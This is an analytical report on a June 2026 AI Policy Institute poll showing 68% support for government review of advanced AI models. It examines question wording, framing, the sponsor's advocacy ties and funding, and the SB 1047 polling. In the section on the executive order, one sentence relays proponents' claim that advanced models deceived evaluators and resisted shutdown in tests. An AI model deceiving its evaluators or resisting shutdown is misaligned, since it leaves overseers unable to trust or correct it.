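# The AI Policy Institute's June 2026 poll on government review of advanced AI models

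## The poll, its sponsor and the dispute of June 2026

On June 10 and 11, 2026, the AI Policy Institute (AIPI), an American group that researches and advocates AI regulation, surveyed 1,007 likely US voters online about how the government should oversee artificial intelligence. In one question, AIPI asked whether the government should leave companies mostly to test their own models or create a formal review for the most advanced models before their wide release. *AI Toplines* (2026) reports that 68% of respondents chose the review, 20% chose to leave testing mostly to companies and 12% were not sure. Majorities of Democrats (76%), Republicans (64%) and independents (63%) chose the review. AIPI gives a margin of error of 4.2 percentage points in either direction to allow for chance in who was sampled.

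An advanced model, or frontier model, is one of the most capable AI models at a given time, such as those behind the leading chatbots. Pre-release review means examining such a model for serious risks before its developer makes it widely available. A reviewer might check whether the model would help someone build a biological weapon or break into a power company's network. The US government already does some of this testing through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an office of the National Institute of Standards and Technology that has agreements with several major AI companies to test their models.

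A likely voter is someone the pollster expects to vote in the next election, so the 68% describes a narrower group than all American adults. AIPI found its respondents through opt-in panels, whose members signed up to take online surveys and were not picked at random. Toplines list a poll's questions and the percentage of respondents who gave each answer. Crosstabs break those answers down by group, such as age or party.

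### The AI Policy Institute

Daniel Colson, who had earlier co-founded the financial technology company Reserve, founded the AI Policy Institute (AIPI) in 2023. The group introduced itself that August with a poll and a press release, *Poll Shows Overwhelming Concern About Risks From AI as New Institute Launches*, which openly described the purpose of its polls. AIPI wrote that the AI field lacked an organization to "gauge and shape public opinion" and recommend legislation, and that it would fill that role. Its mission included the ability to "pressure lawmakers to take action".

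According to the release, the polling was also meant to work as advocacy, with regular surveys making AIPI an authority that lawmakers consult on AI. Politicians who learned that a strong majority of voters wanted slower development would then have a reason to support it. AIPI acknowledged that this plan had a weakness, because voters did not yet care about AI as much as about other issues. It attributed this to AI having had only moderate effects on them so far.

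AIPI now uses milder language on its website, where it calls itself an independent research organization and does not mention pressure. Its older purpose is easier to recognize in its appeals to donors. On a 2026 fundraising page, AIPI describes its mission as channeling "public concern into effective governance" and counts as success a large increase in awareness of superhuman AI in Congress and among the public. It writes that much of its work concerns the risk that humanity loses control of such systems. It also claims substantial credit for getting more than 30 members of Congress to engage publicly with the subject without dismissing it.

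According to the same page, AIPI spent $1.12 million in 2025 and set a base budget of $3.87 million for 2026, with roughly a quarter of that for polling, research and events. It was still raising money to meet that budget. Its main named donor is the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which runs a grant process for Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. The fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) lists $1,635,000 for AIPI, the second-largest sum on the list. Other recipients include the Center for AI Safety and METR, which tests models for dangerous capabilities. AIPI reports receiving about $2.3 million over twelve months, and lists two grants from the fund, totaling the same $1.635 million, and contributions from individual donors.

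Colson also founded and runs the AI Policy Network, which AIPI's website describes as "an advocacy and lobbying non-profit". Under American tax law, AIPI is a 501(c)(3) charity, so its donors can deduct their gifts but it may do only a limited amount of lobbying, while the Network is a 501(c)(4) and may lobby much more freely. The two share senior staff. AIPI's fundraising page lists Mark Beall, a former Pentagon official, as president, and a biography from the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, lists him as president of the Network. Peter Wildeford is head of policy at AIPI and, according to the research training program MATS, also at the Network.

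The Network lobbies for federal testing protocols for advanced AI, according to Legis1, a site that covers legislation. In the June poll, AIPI was therefore asking voters about a policy close to one that its sister organization was seeking from Congress.

By June 2026 AIPI had been polling on such questions for almost three years. For its first survey it hired YouGov, an established polling firm, which questioned 1,001 voters in July 2023. The survey found that 72% wanted to slow AI development and 8% wanted to speed it up, and that more than three times as many voters favored a federal agency to regulate AI as opposed one. The AI Policy Institute's *New Poll* reports a later survey in which respondents chose among four broad approaches to governing AI, and 80% preferred the one with mandatory security standards and safety measures for the most advanced models. AIPI followed the June 10 and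 11 fieldwork a week later with a poll on three bills about exports of AI chips. The AI Policy Institute's *Bipartisan Majorities Back Three AI Chip Security Bills, New AIPI Poll Finds* (2026) reports that support ranged from 60% to 66%. By then AIPI no longer relied on a firm like YouGov to do the survey work. It designed and administered the June 10 and 11 questionnaire itself and bought access to respondents through Cint Exchange, a supplier of online panels.

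An opponent of mandatory review could reasonably discount the 68% figure because of this record. An organization that set out to shape opinion also chooses the questions, the alternative to review that respondents are offered, and the timing of the poll. Each choice can change the result without any falsification. A supporter of review could reply that AIPI's access to both parties depends on figures that survive scrutiny, and that it published some results that fit poorly with its own calls for caution. For instance, voters preferred safety requirements to a temporary ban on more powerful systems by 66% to 21%, and only half of those under 35 chose required review over voluntary review, compared with 65% of the whole sample.

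Both inferences are fair, but neither settles whether the number is reliable. The published wording is more useful. Because AIPI released the text of all 35 questions, outsiders can see what respondents read before they answered, and can put the same question to a different sample or pair government review with a different alternative. They can also make simpler checks. AIPI's 2023 release gave the share of voters who thought AI could accidentally cause a catastrophe as 83% in its opening lines and 86% in its list of findings, and readers could find the correct figure in the toplines.

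Such files contain percentages rather than individual answers, so nobody can use them to redo the weighting. They also don't show whether AIPI drafted any questions and then dropped them.

### From Claude Mythos to a voluntary order

Federal review of AI models came under active discussion in the two months before the poll. On April 7 Anthropic, a leading AI developer, gave a group of technology and cybersecurity firms a preview of Claude Mythos, then its most advanced model, but withheld it from the general public. Mythos could find and exploit weaknesses in widely used software. Nolan (2026) reported in *Fortune* that the company was worried about unprecedented cybersecurity risks and a greater likelihood of large-scale, AI-driven attacks that year. The selected firms used the model to look for weaknesses in their own code, under an arrangement Anthropic called Project Glasswing.

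On June 2, Anthropic wrote in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that its roughly 50 initial partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, and that it would extend access to about 150 more organizations.

Anthropic had in effect reviewed its own model before release and acted on the result, though no federal law required it to. Opponents of government review could point out that a company had dealt with the danger without any instruction from Washington. Supporters could point out that no federal law would have stopped a less cautious developer from selling a similar model to the public.

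In early May, the *New York Times* reported that the administration might sign an executive order directing several agencies to test new models for safety. Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026), published on May 4 after the Times report, described a separate plan for the Pentagon to lead safety testing of AI used by federal, state and local governments. One of Axios' sources said work on this plan had begun before Mythos appeared, so not all of the government's plans began as a response to that model. A White House official would say only that any announcement would come from the president.

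A day later, Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) reported that the order under discussion would set up a working group of technology executives and officials to design the oversight process, which could include a formal government review. White House staff had already briefed Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Some officials wanted a weaker arrangement in which the government would see new models first but could not block their release.

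Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, gave the most sweeping version on May 6. Bloomberg Government's *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says* (2026) reports that he described a process in which models would reach the public once they had "been proven safe, just like an FDA drug". The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) must approve a new drug before a company can sell it, so the comparison implied a power to block a model's release. AIPI used the same comparison in the question that produced the 68%.

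On June 2, eight days before AIPI began its fieldwork, President Trump signed an order asking developers to voluntarily submit their models for a security review. AIPI's respondents were judging an option that the White House had discussed in May but had not adopted in June. Few of them are likely to have known this, and AIPI did not tell them in the questionnaire. In another question, it said that White House officials were considering an executive order on a more formal review, but it did not mention the order Trump had just signed.

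Whether review should be compulsory remained in dispute. *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), the AI Policy Institute's report on the survey, lists voluntary versus required review among the questions dividing the federal proposals then in circulation, along with whether states should keep authority over AI while federal rules take shape. The report also summarizes the wider argument, in which skeptics of regulation hold that AI is already speeding up drug discovery and widening access to legal and medical expertise, and that premature rules would sacrifice those gains and give ground to China. Proponents answer that advanced models have deceived their evaluators and resisted shutdown in controlled tests. They add that the abilities useful for finding drugs also make biological weapons easier to build, and that failures which are manageable today will be intolerable in systems that run critical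 infrastructure.

### Publication and press coverage

AIPI published the toplines, the crosstabs and *The AI Safety Majority* in June, with a web version of the report. The 68% figure appears once in the report, as one bar in a chart comparing eight ways of asking about federal oversight, with support ranging from 59% to 78%. AIPI gave the most prominence to the 78% who preferred mandatory safety standards to no regulation and the 86% who agreed that the most powerful systems should have a guaranteed off switch.

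USA TODAY led a June 29 story by Fernando Cervantes Jr. with the 68% figure, and the Miami Herald ran the syndicated article as *How do Democrats, Republicans feel about AI?*. Cervantes gave the poll's dates, sample size, margin of error and results for all three party groups, and mentioned that the June 2 order was voluntary. The article then turns to data centers, which 70% of Americans told Gallup they would oppose in their communities, and to a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez to halt their construction. Cervantes describes the pollster only as "Washington-based" and does not mention that AIPI campaigns for regulation.

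A second article, published the same day on the technology site Tech.co, left out the 68%. Cawley (2026), in *Americans Want AI Regulation, Regardless of Political Party*, used the figures that AIPI itself had stressed, such as the 82% of Democrats and 77% of Republicans who wanted regulatory guardrails, and the 72% of each party who backed mandatory safety tests before release. This choice of questions made the parties look closer, because they differ by five points on guardrails and not at all on testing, compared with twelve points in the USA TODAY figures. The headline also referred to "Americans", although the figures were for likely voters.

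USA TODAY made a smaller change, reporting that 68% "would support" a formal review process. The AI Policy Institute had asked which of two approaches people preferred, and a person can prefer government review to company self-testing without being keen on either. When the institute separately asked the same respondents whether they supported or opposed a formal safety review for advanced models, 65% supported it and 19% opposed it.

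## The question behind the 68%, and the survey's other questions on review

The 68% comes from question 15 of the June survey. Respondents had already given their gender, education and race, said how they voted in 2024, rated Donald Trump and Joe Biden, and answered four questions about government checks on advanced AI.

In question 15, the AI Policy Institute first told respondents that some officials feared heavy regulation of AI would produce "red tape" and hold back innovation in the United States, while others thought the most advanced models might need a safety review "similar to how new drugs are reviewed before they go on the market". Respondents then chose between two approaches. Under "light-touch oversight", the government would mostly leave companies to test their own models and "would step in mainly after problems occur". Under "safety review", the government would set up a formal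 process for reviewing the most advanced models before their wide release. Excluding the 12% who were not sure, about 77% chose safety review.

### One alternative, described by AIPI

The 68% is therefore the share who preferred review to one alternative, as AIPI described it. The question had no option for people who wanted the government to test models only with a company's consent, or for those who wanted outside auditors to do the testing. They had to pick the nearer of the two options or answer "not sure".

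Question 15 also told respondents that under light-touch oversight, the government would mostly wait for something to go wrong. Defenders of that approach would probably describe it differently, perhaps by stressing that developers understand their own models best, an argument AIPI did include in question 16. Respondents had just read in question 14 about AI models helping with cyberattacks, bioweapons and nuclear attacks, so waiting may have sounded reckless.

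In other respects AIPI wrote the question fairly. The American Association for Public Opinion Research, the pollsters' professional body, warns in *Question Wording* that a question can lead people by citing an authority for one position or giving information about only one side. AIPI attributed both positions to "officials". Its background sentences mentioned a drawback of regulation but no specific danger from AI.

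The comparison with drugs is harder to judge. It echoes Kevin Hassett's remark in May, which Federal News Network's *WH ‘studying’ AI security executive order* (2026) also reported. Most people know that the government checks new medicines, so the comparison makes an unfamiliar policy easier to understand. But one respondent might picture years of trials and a regulator who can refuse approval, while another pictures a quick check by experts. Someone who thinks drug approval is too slow might count the comparison against review. AIPI did not ask respondents how they understood it.

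Several practical matters were also left for respondents to fill in:

- AIPI wrote only that "the government" would create the process. The reviewer could be CAISI, an intelligence agency or a new regulator.
- There was no standard for passing. Respondents did not read which risks the reviewers would look for or how much risk would be too much.
- AIPI gave no threshold for counting a model among the "most advanced".
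- There was no time limit. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, the order that Trump signed on June 2, provides for up to 30 days of voluntary government access, while drug trials usually take years.
- AIPI did not state what would happen to a model that failed.

The last gap matters most because the question doesn't specify whether the government could block a release. Requiring a review "before they can be widely released" sounds like a condition of release, but the wording also fits a process in which the government examines a model, writes a report and lets the company decide. Voters who wanted the government to have approval power would have given the same answer as those who wanted only an inspection, so the 68% doesn't show whether voters support or oppose letting the government block models.

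Question 32 partly fills the gap about the reviewer. AIPI described CAISI, explained that it exists only by executive action, and asked whether Congress should establish it in law. Support was 64%, with 17% opposed and 20% not sure. But AIPI did not ask whether CAISI should run a compulsory review, so the result does not show whether respondents would support giving it new powers.

### Eight questions on oversight

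In its report, the AI Policy Institute groups question 15 with seven others as eight "framings" of federal oversight. The table lists them in questionnaire order, with the argument against oversight that respondents read before answering each one.

| Question | What respondents decided | Argument against oversight | For oversight | For the other side | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | Support or oppose government experts testing advanced models for national security risks | Too much government influence over private companies; slower American development | 59% | 23% | 18% |
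| 12 | Support or oppose a formal safety review before release | Red tape; slower innovation; too much official control over which products reach the public | 65% | 19% | 15% |
| 13 | Required or voluntary government review | None | 65% | 22% | 14% |
| 14 | Focus on safety review or on AI opportunity | The government should help American companies move fast and stay ahead of foreign rivals | 69% | 19% | 12% |
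| 15 | Safety review or light-touch oversight | Red tape; slower innovation | 68% | 20% | 12% |
| 16 | Government-led or company-led safety standards | Companies understand the technology best | 62% | 24% | 14% |
| 26 | Regulatory guardrails or no regulation | None | 78% | 8% | 14% |
| 31 | Support or oppose a bill making companies run safety tests before release | Slower innovation; too much government control | 71% | 13% | 16% |

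These eight questions cover different policies. Only questions 11 to 15 are about the government testing or reviewing models before release. In question 16, the government would set standards and judge whether companies met them, but AIPI did not specify when. In question 26, companies would have to build safety measures into their models. Question 31 describes a bill that would have companies do the testing themselves.

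The two highest figures, 78% and 71%, come from questions 26 and 31. For government review before release, the range is 59% to 69%, compared with the 59% to 78% that AIPI reports. A person could also consistently support the bill in question 31 and choose light-touch oversight in question 15, since companies would test their own models in both cases, although the bill would make the tests compulsory.

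Question 12 is the survey's best check on question 15. It concerns nearly the same policy, but respondents could oppose it without endorsing an alternative. They also read a somewhat fuller case against review, including the complaint that officials would have too much control over "which AI products reach the public". That complaint is the closest AIPI came in these eight questions to raising approval power. Support for review was still 65%, only three points lower than in question 15. We would expect a much larger gap if the unflattering description of light-touch oversight had produced most of the 68%.

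Question 13 also helps AIPI's case, because it compares required review with the government's actual policy, under which companies may decline to have their models tested. Respondents still preferred required review, by 65% to 22%. However, they read no argument for keeping review voluntary, such as the claim that companies share more with a government that cannot punish them, or that a voluntary system can start sooner. It isn't clear how many people such arguments would have persuaded.

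The lowest figure, 59%, is the hardest to explain, because question 11 named cyberattacks, bioweapons and nuclear attacks and described testing that was already under way, which seems a modest thing to support. One possible explanation is the question just before it, which asked respondents to rate Trump. The Pew Research Center's *Writing Survey Questions* describes a similar effect in a December 2008 poll. Among respondents who had just judged President Bush's performance, 88% were dissatisfied with the state of the country, compared with 78% of those who had not. AIPI's respondents may likewise have been thinking of Trump's government when they read "the federal government", which would fit with the lower support among Democrats (56%) than Republicans (65%). The critics' point about government influence over private companies is another possibility. AIPI changed too many things between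 questions to separate the two explanations.

Answers to questions 14 and 16 suggest that voters are a little surer that they want safety checks than that they want the government in charge of them. Safety review beat a focus on opportunity by 50 points, while government-led standards beat company-led ones by 38. In *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) found a similar ordering with a better-designed experiment, which randomly varied the features of proposed rules in seven countries. Putting safety ahead of innovation raised a proposal's chance of being chosen about four times as much as putting governments in charge instead of companies. American respondents preferred government authority too.

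### How the other option changes the answer

AIPI's survey clearly shows that support for a policy depends on the alternative it is paired with. In questions 26 to 28, AIPI offered respondents three approaches to AI regulation, two at a time, and in questions 33 to 35 it did the same with three approaches to local data centers.

| Question | Winning option | Losing option | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
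| 26 | Guardrails, 78% | No regulation, 8% | 14% |
| 27 | Ban on more powerful AI, 63% | No regulation, 17% | 19% |
| 28 | Guardrails, 66% | Ban on more powerful AI, 21% | 13% |
| 33 | No new local data centers, 57% | Data centers with no AI rules, 21% | 22% |
| 34 | Data centers with AI guardrails, 73% | Data centers with no AI rules, 6% | 20% |
| 35 | Data centers with AI guardrails, 47% | No new local data centers, 38% | 15% |

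The ban would make it illegal to build AI systems more powerful than today's until research had shown that they would be safe. Under "no regulation", users would carry all the responsibility for illegal activity and model developers would face no new rules. Offered only these two options, 63% chose the ban. In the next question, AIPI replaced "no regulation" with guardrails, meaning mandatory safety and security measures that include preventing the use of AI to make bioweapons. Support for the ban fell to 21%, so at least two-thirds of the people who had chosen it no longer did.

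None of them had to change their mind. A voter who likes guardrails best, a ban second and no regulation least would sincerely pick the ban in question 27 and guardrails in question 28. A choice between two options shows which one a person prefers, but not what they would have picked from a longer list.

The AI Policy Institute (AIPI) accepts this reasoning when it discusses the ban, writing in its report that support for the ban "reads like a refusal of the unregulated alternative" more than a call for prohibition. The same reasoning applies to question 15, but AIPI does not use it there. A voter whose first choice was voluntary testing, second choice a formal review, and last choice a government that waits for problems would have been in the 68%.

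Only 22% chose voluntary review when AIPI offered it in question 13, which limits how many voters like this there could be. In the toplines, 68% chose safety review in question 15 and 65% chose required review in question 13, so between 33% and 65% must have chosen both. The true share is probably nearer the top of that range, since people who like one kind of review tend to like another. But nobody can tell from the published results, and AIPI would need to release individual answers or at least a table of one question against the other.

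The data-center questions show a smaller shift of the same kind. Of those surveyed, 57% would have kept new data centers out of their community when the alternative was data centers with no AI-specific rules, but 38% would have done so when the alternative came with guardrails. According to the AI Policy Institute's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Falls When AI Safety Guardrails are Attached* (2026), opposition depends less on the data centers themselves than on whether they come with rules.

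That reading goes somewhat beyond the evidence. Besides safety, the guardrails option mentioned transparency rules and job protections such as worker retraining, and respondents could have been responding to any of these. AI guardrails also wouldn't address the complaints about energy, water and noise that the Miami Herald article lists as common objections to data centers. Some people may have chosen the ban in question 33 because it was the only available way to ask for AI rules. Others may have seen the regulated data center as a sensible compromise without thinking much about the rules. AIPI also claims in its press release that data centers with guardrails have "majority support". A majority did prefer them to unregulated ones, but only a 47% plurality preferred them to a local ban.

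A more attractive alternative in question 15 could reduce the 68%, possibly by a lot. AIPI never asked respondents to choose between formal government review and, for example, mandatory company testing checked by independent auditors. Many of the 71% who supported the testing bill in question 31 might have found that an acceptable compromise.

### What AIPI says about its design

The AI Policy Institute writes in its report that it measured preferences mainly through forced choices with each option "paired against its strongest objection", used split samples to test different framings, and followed standard practice with "neutral ordering, balanced framing, and no advocacy-push items". The questionnaire only partly supports these claims.

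In ten questions, AIPI asked respondents to choose between two described approaches. It gave a reason for preferring less government involvement in three of them (questions 14, 15 and 16) and none in the other seven. Question 13 is a single line asking which approach to review people would prefer, followed by the descriptions. Questions 26 to 28 have the same form, although AIPI calls them the "central questions" and describes them as presenting regulation with "the counterargument attached". Even if the rival option is itself the objection, as AIPI could answer, "no regulation", which 8% chose, is about the easiest alternative for guardrails to beat, and respondents read nothing about what might be gained from leaving developers alone.

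Even where AIPI included an objection, it was not always the strongest one. AIPI's own summary of the skeptics' case includes losing ground to China and giving up medical advances, but neither appears in question 15. In question 29, on shared international safety standards, respondents read that China might continue developing AI without restrictions while agreements slowed American progress. Support was 55%, with 26% opposed, the weakest result for any safety proposal that AIPI asked people to support or oppose. The mention of China may not be the cause, since international agreements raise other worries, but the result suggests it would be worth testing a version of question 15 that includes the China argument.

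AIPI's claim about split samples is more puzzling. AIPI writes that its range of 59% to 78% came from split-sample experiments, in which a pollster randomly divides respondents into groups and gives each group a different version of a question. The groups should otherwise be alike, so a large difference in their answers must come from the wording.

The published files show no sign that different respondents were given different wordings. The AI Policy Institute's *AI Crosstabs* (2026) lists 1,007 respondents for each of the eight framings except question 14, which has 1,006. If the sample had been split into two equal groups, each framing would have had around 500. Only two questions in the survey went to noticeably fewer people, and neither involves wording. Question 6 asked 2024 voters whom they had voted for, and question 8 asked people who identified with neither party which one they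 leaned toward. AIPI may have run experiments that it did not publish, but the range in its report comes from the same people answering eight different questions.

Because the same people answered questions 27 and 28, the fall in support for a ban between them cannot come from a difference between two samples. But people who have already taken a position may stick to it. When Pew Research Center asked in November 2008 whether Republican leaders should work with Barack Obama, 81% of those who had first answered a question about Democratic leaders working with Republicans said yes, compared with 66% of those who had not. AIPI's respondents had taken a position on government checks four times before question 15, and most had favored them each time.

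### What respondents had read by question 15

Those four questions also gave respondents a lot of information. In question 11 they read that advanced models might help with "cyberattacks, bioweapons, nuclear attacks, or other dangerous uses". In question 12 AIPI compared AI with other products that could affect public safety. The option for more safety review in question 14 listed the three kinds of attack again and added threats to critical infrastructure. Question 15 came next and mentioned no danger, but respondents had already read about the dangers in the earlier questions.

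AAPOR describes a much cruder use of this technique in a survey for the tobacco industry, which opposed the Texas attorney general Dan Morales. The pollsters asked whether Morales deserved re-election, made a series of slanted statements about his record, and asked again. Support for re-electing him fell from 42% to 21%. AIPI prepared its respondents more fairly. Questions 11 and 12 also included the critics' arguments, and question 14 mentioned foreign competition, so by question 15 respondents had heard about red tape and slower innovation as well as bioweapons.

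The earlier questions gave people reasons on both sides, but a nuclear attack is more vivid and alarming than a slower product launch. I suspect this difference raised support for review somewhat, though the published results can't show by how much. "Neutral ordering" usually means rotating the questions so that some respondents see question 15 before the others, but AIPI's files don't show whether it did this.

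The order of the answers may have slightly reduced support for review. According to Pew Research Center, people who fill in a survey themselves tend to choose options near the top of a list. In questions 13 to 16, the toplines list the lighter approach first and the stricter one second. If respondents saw them in that order, the stricter options won even though the order favored the lighter ones.

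Question 12 has a separate problem. It described an order as under consideration, which reflected the debate in May, and left out the order Trump had signed on June 2. A voter who knew that a voluntary system was coming might have thought that was enough. A Trump supporter who read that the White House was interested in formal review might have been more willing to support it.

Most of the remaining questions fall into two groups. In one group of eight, including questions 11, 12, 29, 31 and 32, AIPI gave both sides' arguments and asked whether respondents supported or opposed a proposal. The other three questions in this group concerned limits on sharing AI technology with adversaries (64% in support, 16% opposed), cybersecurity requirements for AI developers (70% to 14%) and protection for whistleblowers at AI companies (69% to 14%). Support across all eight ranged from 55% to 71%.

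In questions 18 to 20, AIPI instead asked whether people agreed with a statement. 84% agreed that losing control of AI is a serious risk that Congress should address, 82% that companies should not build systems smarter than humans before they can show control over them, and 86% that the most powerful systems should have a guaranteed off switch. Pew advises against this format because some people, especially those with less education, tend to agree with whatever statement they read. An off switch is also easy to support. The 86%, AIPI's most prominent figure, came from this format, which includes no opposing argument, so it is not directly comparable to the 68%.

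AIPI also asked four broader questions:

- 74% expected AI to become a more important political issue, and 15% a less important one.
- 71% put keeping powerful AI from America's enemies, and preserving the country's strategic advantage, ahead of developers' freedom to innovate, which 17% chose.
- 56% were more concerned than excited about AI, and 18% more excited.
- Half would let states regulate AI until Congress passes a law, 20% would let states set their own rules, and 16% would bar them from regulating it.

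### AIPI's reply

AIPI has a reasonable answer to much of this. If the 68% depended on one convenient choice of words, other wordings should have produced a defeat or at least a close result. AIPI correctly points out that oversight won in all eight framings, by at least five to two each time. Even in question 11, the least favorable, 59% supported testing and 23% opposed it. AIPI also acknowledges in its web summary that "the size of the oversight majority depends on the question".

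I find this reply persuasive about the direction of opinion among the people AIPI surveyed. Only a very large effect of question order or wording could turn a 36-point lead into a deficit, and review remained popular in question 12, where people could simply say no to it. The reply is less persuasive as a defense of any particular number. One organization wrote all eight questions and put them to the same people in one sitting, three were not about government review before release, and none asked voters to accept a stated delay or a government veto.

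AIPI's report also claims more than its percentages can show when it says that "the same majority" prefers binding oversight across the framings. The eight majorities may include different people, which AIPI could check from the individual answers it already holds. To measure the effect of the earlier questions, AIPI would need a new survey that put question 15 first for a random half of respondents. It could use the same survey to test a description of light-touch oversight written by someone who favors it.

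## How much wording can change support for AI regulation

In the summer of 2024, rival pollsters described the same AI bill to Californians in very different ways, and their results show how much wording can change answers on a subject close to question 15's. The bill, SB 1047, would have required developers of the largest and most expensive AI models to make safety plans to prevent mass harm. It would also have let the state's attorney general sue if a developer ignored its plan and its model caused or threatened such harm. The legislature passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September.

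### Three descriptions of SB 1047

The AI Policy Institute's *SB 1047 Survey* (2024), a July 9 poll of 1,000 Californians, shows 59% in favor of the bill and 20% against. From August 9 to 12, the polling firm Bold Decision asked 1,005 likely voters about the bill. Rosenblatt's *California Statewide Survey regarding AI* (2024) reported the results as 28% in favor and 46% against. The California Chamber of Commerce promoted this result shortly before the legislature's final votes.

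AIPI then wrote a new question with Dean Ball, a research fellow at George Mason University's Mercatus Center who was skeptical of regulating AI. They put it to 1,018 likely voters on September 13 and 14. The AI Policy Institute's *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll* reports that 62% supported the bill and 25% opposed it.

| | AIPI, July | Bold Decision, August | AIPI and Ball, September |
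|---|---|---|---|
| What the bill requires | Safety tests by companies that develop advanced AI | Obedience to a new state agency that determines how AI models can be developed | Safety protocols, audits and certification by developers of large models |
| Penalties | Liability for catastrophic harm if the developer did not take precautions | Fines of potentially tens of millions of dollars on small startups | Civil actions by the attorney general |
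| New regulator | Not mentioned | A "state regulatory agency" and "state bureaucrats" | A state board |
| Case for the bill | AI could aid cyberattacks and biological weapons | None | AI could aid cyberattacks and biological weapons |
| Case against the bill | Less innovation, red tape, companies leaving, harm to small and open-source developers | Companies leaving and taking jobs and investment with them | Power concentrated in the AI industry, harm to open-source AI |
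| Result | 59% for, 20% against | 28% for, 46% against | 62% for, 25% against |

(Open-source AI here means models that developers publish for others to use and modify.)

Bold Decision did not tell its respondents that the bill had anything to do with safety. It also asked them whether California should lead the AI industry, telling them that AI could bring the state $400 billion in investment and up to 11 million jobs within five years, just before they read about a law that might drive those jobs away.

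The claim about small startups was misleading. According to The American Prospect, the bill applied only to developers that spent more than $100 million on training a model, more than any model known at the time was estimated to have cost. The bill's author, State Senator Scott Wiener, complained that the question "describes a made-up bill no one is authoring". The Chamber replied that the wording came from the bill.

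The Chamber had a point about the new agency. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of an early version of the bill, *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), lists a state entity to oversee the development of these models among its provisions. AIPI left the agency out of its main question in July but asked about it separately.

AIPI's July respondents favored the bill by almost three to one after reading nearly all of Bold Decision's objections, including that it would create red tape, drive companies out of the state and burden small developers, and that its supporters were "fear mongering". So the objections alone probably did not reverse the result. Bold Decision also removed the reasons for the bill, made the penalties sound larger and more arbitrary, and asked its question right after a favorable account of the industry. With all of these changes, opposition was still just short of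 a majority.

A change in public opinion over the summer probably doesn't explain the 31-point fall. The American Prospect lists two other AIPI polls, one from early August with 65% in favor and one released in late August with 70%, so support was high both before and after Bold Decision's poll. Sampling error is far too small to explain the fall.

But these were separate samples, and no pollster randomly assigned people to different wordings. The firms may also have reached different kinds of voters. Bold Decision offered "neutral", which 26% chose, while AIPI's July poll offered "not sure", which 22% chose. The comparison therefore can't show how many points each phrase shifted support. It does show that one-sided wording can turn a majority for AI regulation into a minority, and that a question written with a critic of the bill did not do this.

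That second finding helps AIPI because Ball's agreement makes it harder to claim that AIPI rigged the question. But his agreement does not make the question neutral. The joint version left out jobs and companies leaving, arguably the opponents' most effective points with ordinary voters, and used the more specialized argument about open-source AI. AIPI also recruited respondents through online panels in both July and September, so the collaboration tested the wording but not the recruitment method.

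Supporters of the bill also used wording that favored their side. Economic Security Project Action's *Registered Voter Omnibus* (2024) reports a national question asked from September 11 to 13. Voters read that AI might be used to shut down the power grid or disrupt the financial system, and that companies would have to add "reasonable safeguards". About four in five supported the bill.

### Smaller changes within one sample

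Ball and AIPI asked the same people two more questions about which side they agreed with. These are more useful for judging an ordinary, reasonably fair question because differences between samples cannot affect the comparison.

| What respondents considered | With supporters | With opponents | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| The bill, with a short case for and against | 62% | 25% | 37 points |
| A longer set of arguments from both sides | 54% | 28% | 26 points |
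| Arguments with prominent backers and critics named | 48% | 33% | 15 points |

The lead shrank by 22 points, but the same side stayed ahead. The questions differ slightly, since a voter can support a bill and still think its critics have the better arguments. Earlier questions may also have affected answers to later ones.

The names themselves seem to have affected support. Critics of the bill included Nancy Pelosi, the Democratic former House speaker, and supporters included Elon Musk. Among Democrats, 68% supported the bill in the first question, but only 50% sided with its supporters once they saw the names. Republican support fell much less, from 53% to 47%. The gap between the parties shrank from 15 points to 3, probably because some Democrats recognized politicians they trusted among the critics.

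In AIPI's July poll, support was also lower when a question mentioned the body that would do the regulating. Respondents judged parts of the bill separately, without reading arguments. 74% supported safety measures for advanced models and 67% supported requiring companies to test large models for catastrophic capabilities, but only 53% supported a new "Frontier Model Division" to oversee compliance. Just 13% opposed the division. Most of the drop in support came from more people answering "not sure", which suggests that people were unfamiliar with the proposed office more than they disliked it.

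Conservatives may react more strongly to wording. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups from July and August 2026 in which participants rated messages as they heard them. Conservatives accepted specific measures, such as government testing of AI systems, more readily than "more regulation" in general, because they distrusted bureaucracy. Focus groups are too small to estimate percentages for the population, but these reactions fit the 2024 results.

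### The comparison with drug regulation

Other pollsters had compared AI oversight with drug approval before AIPI did. In January 2023, Monmouth University asked Americans whether they favored having a federal agency oversee AI much as the FDA oversees drugs and medical devices, and found 55% in favor and 41% opposed. Rethink Priorities, a research organization, asked a very similar question that April and estimated that 70% were in favor and 21% opposed.

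The wording was nearly the same, so something else must explain most of the 15-point difference. Rethink Priorities recruited 2,444 people through Prolific, an online pool of study participants, and adjusted their answers to match the population. Monmouth surveyed a sample of 805. AI was also in the news a great deal between the two polls. The coverage included an open letter calling for a pause on some AI research, which Rethink Priorities asked about in the same survey.

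Differences in optimism do not explain why Rethink Priorities found more support for FDA-style regulation than Monmouth did. Rethink Priorities estimated that 48% of Americans expected AI to do more good than harm, while Monmouth had found only 9%. People who expected more good were less likely to want FDA-style regulation, so the more optimistic sample should have supported it less.

These polls are now mainly of historical interest because respondents were judging the AI of early 2023. They also can't show how the comparison to the FDA affected support, because neither pollster asked half the sample a question mentioning the FDA and the other half the same question without it.

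In the more recent *AI Models Republican Voter Survey* (2026), Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a group that advocates AI regulation, asked 750 Republican voters how the government should approach risky AI systems. 50% chose a required safety review like the FDA's, 41% chose a rule that the government must approve systems before release, and 9% chose neither. Since the FDA can refuse approval, the first option could easily include the second. Respondents may have understood "review" as milder than approval, or simply preferred the familiar comparison to the FDA.

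### Experiments on wording and competing goals

Randomized experiments, which assign people by chance to read different versions of a message or question, provide evidence about the effect of wording that the SB 1047 polls do not.

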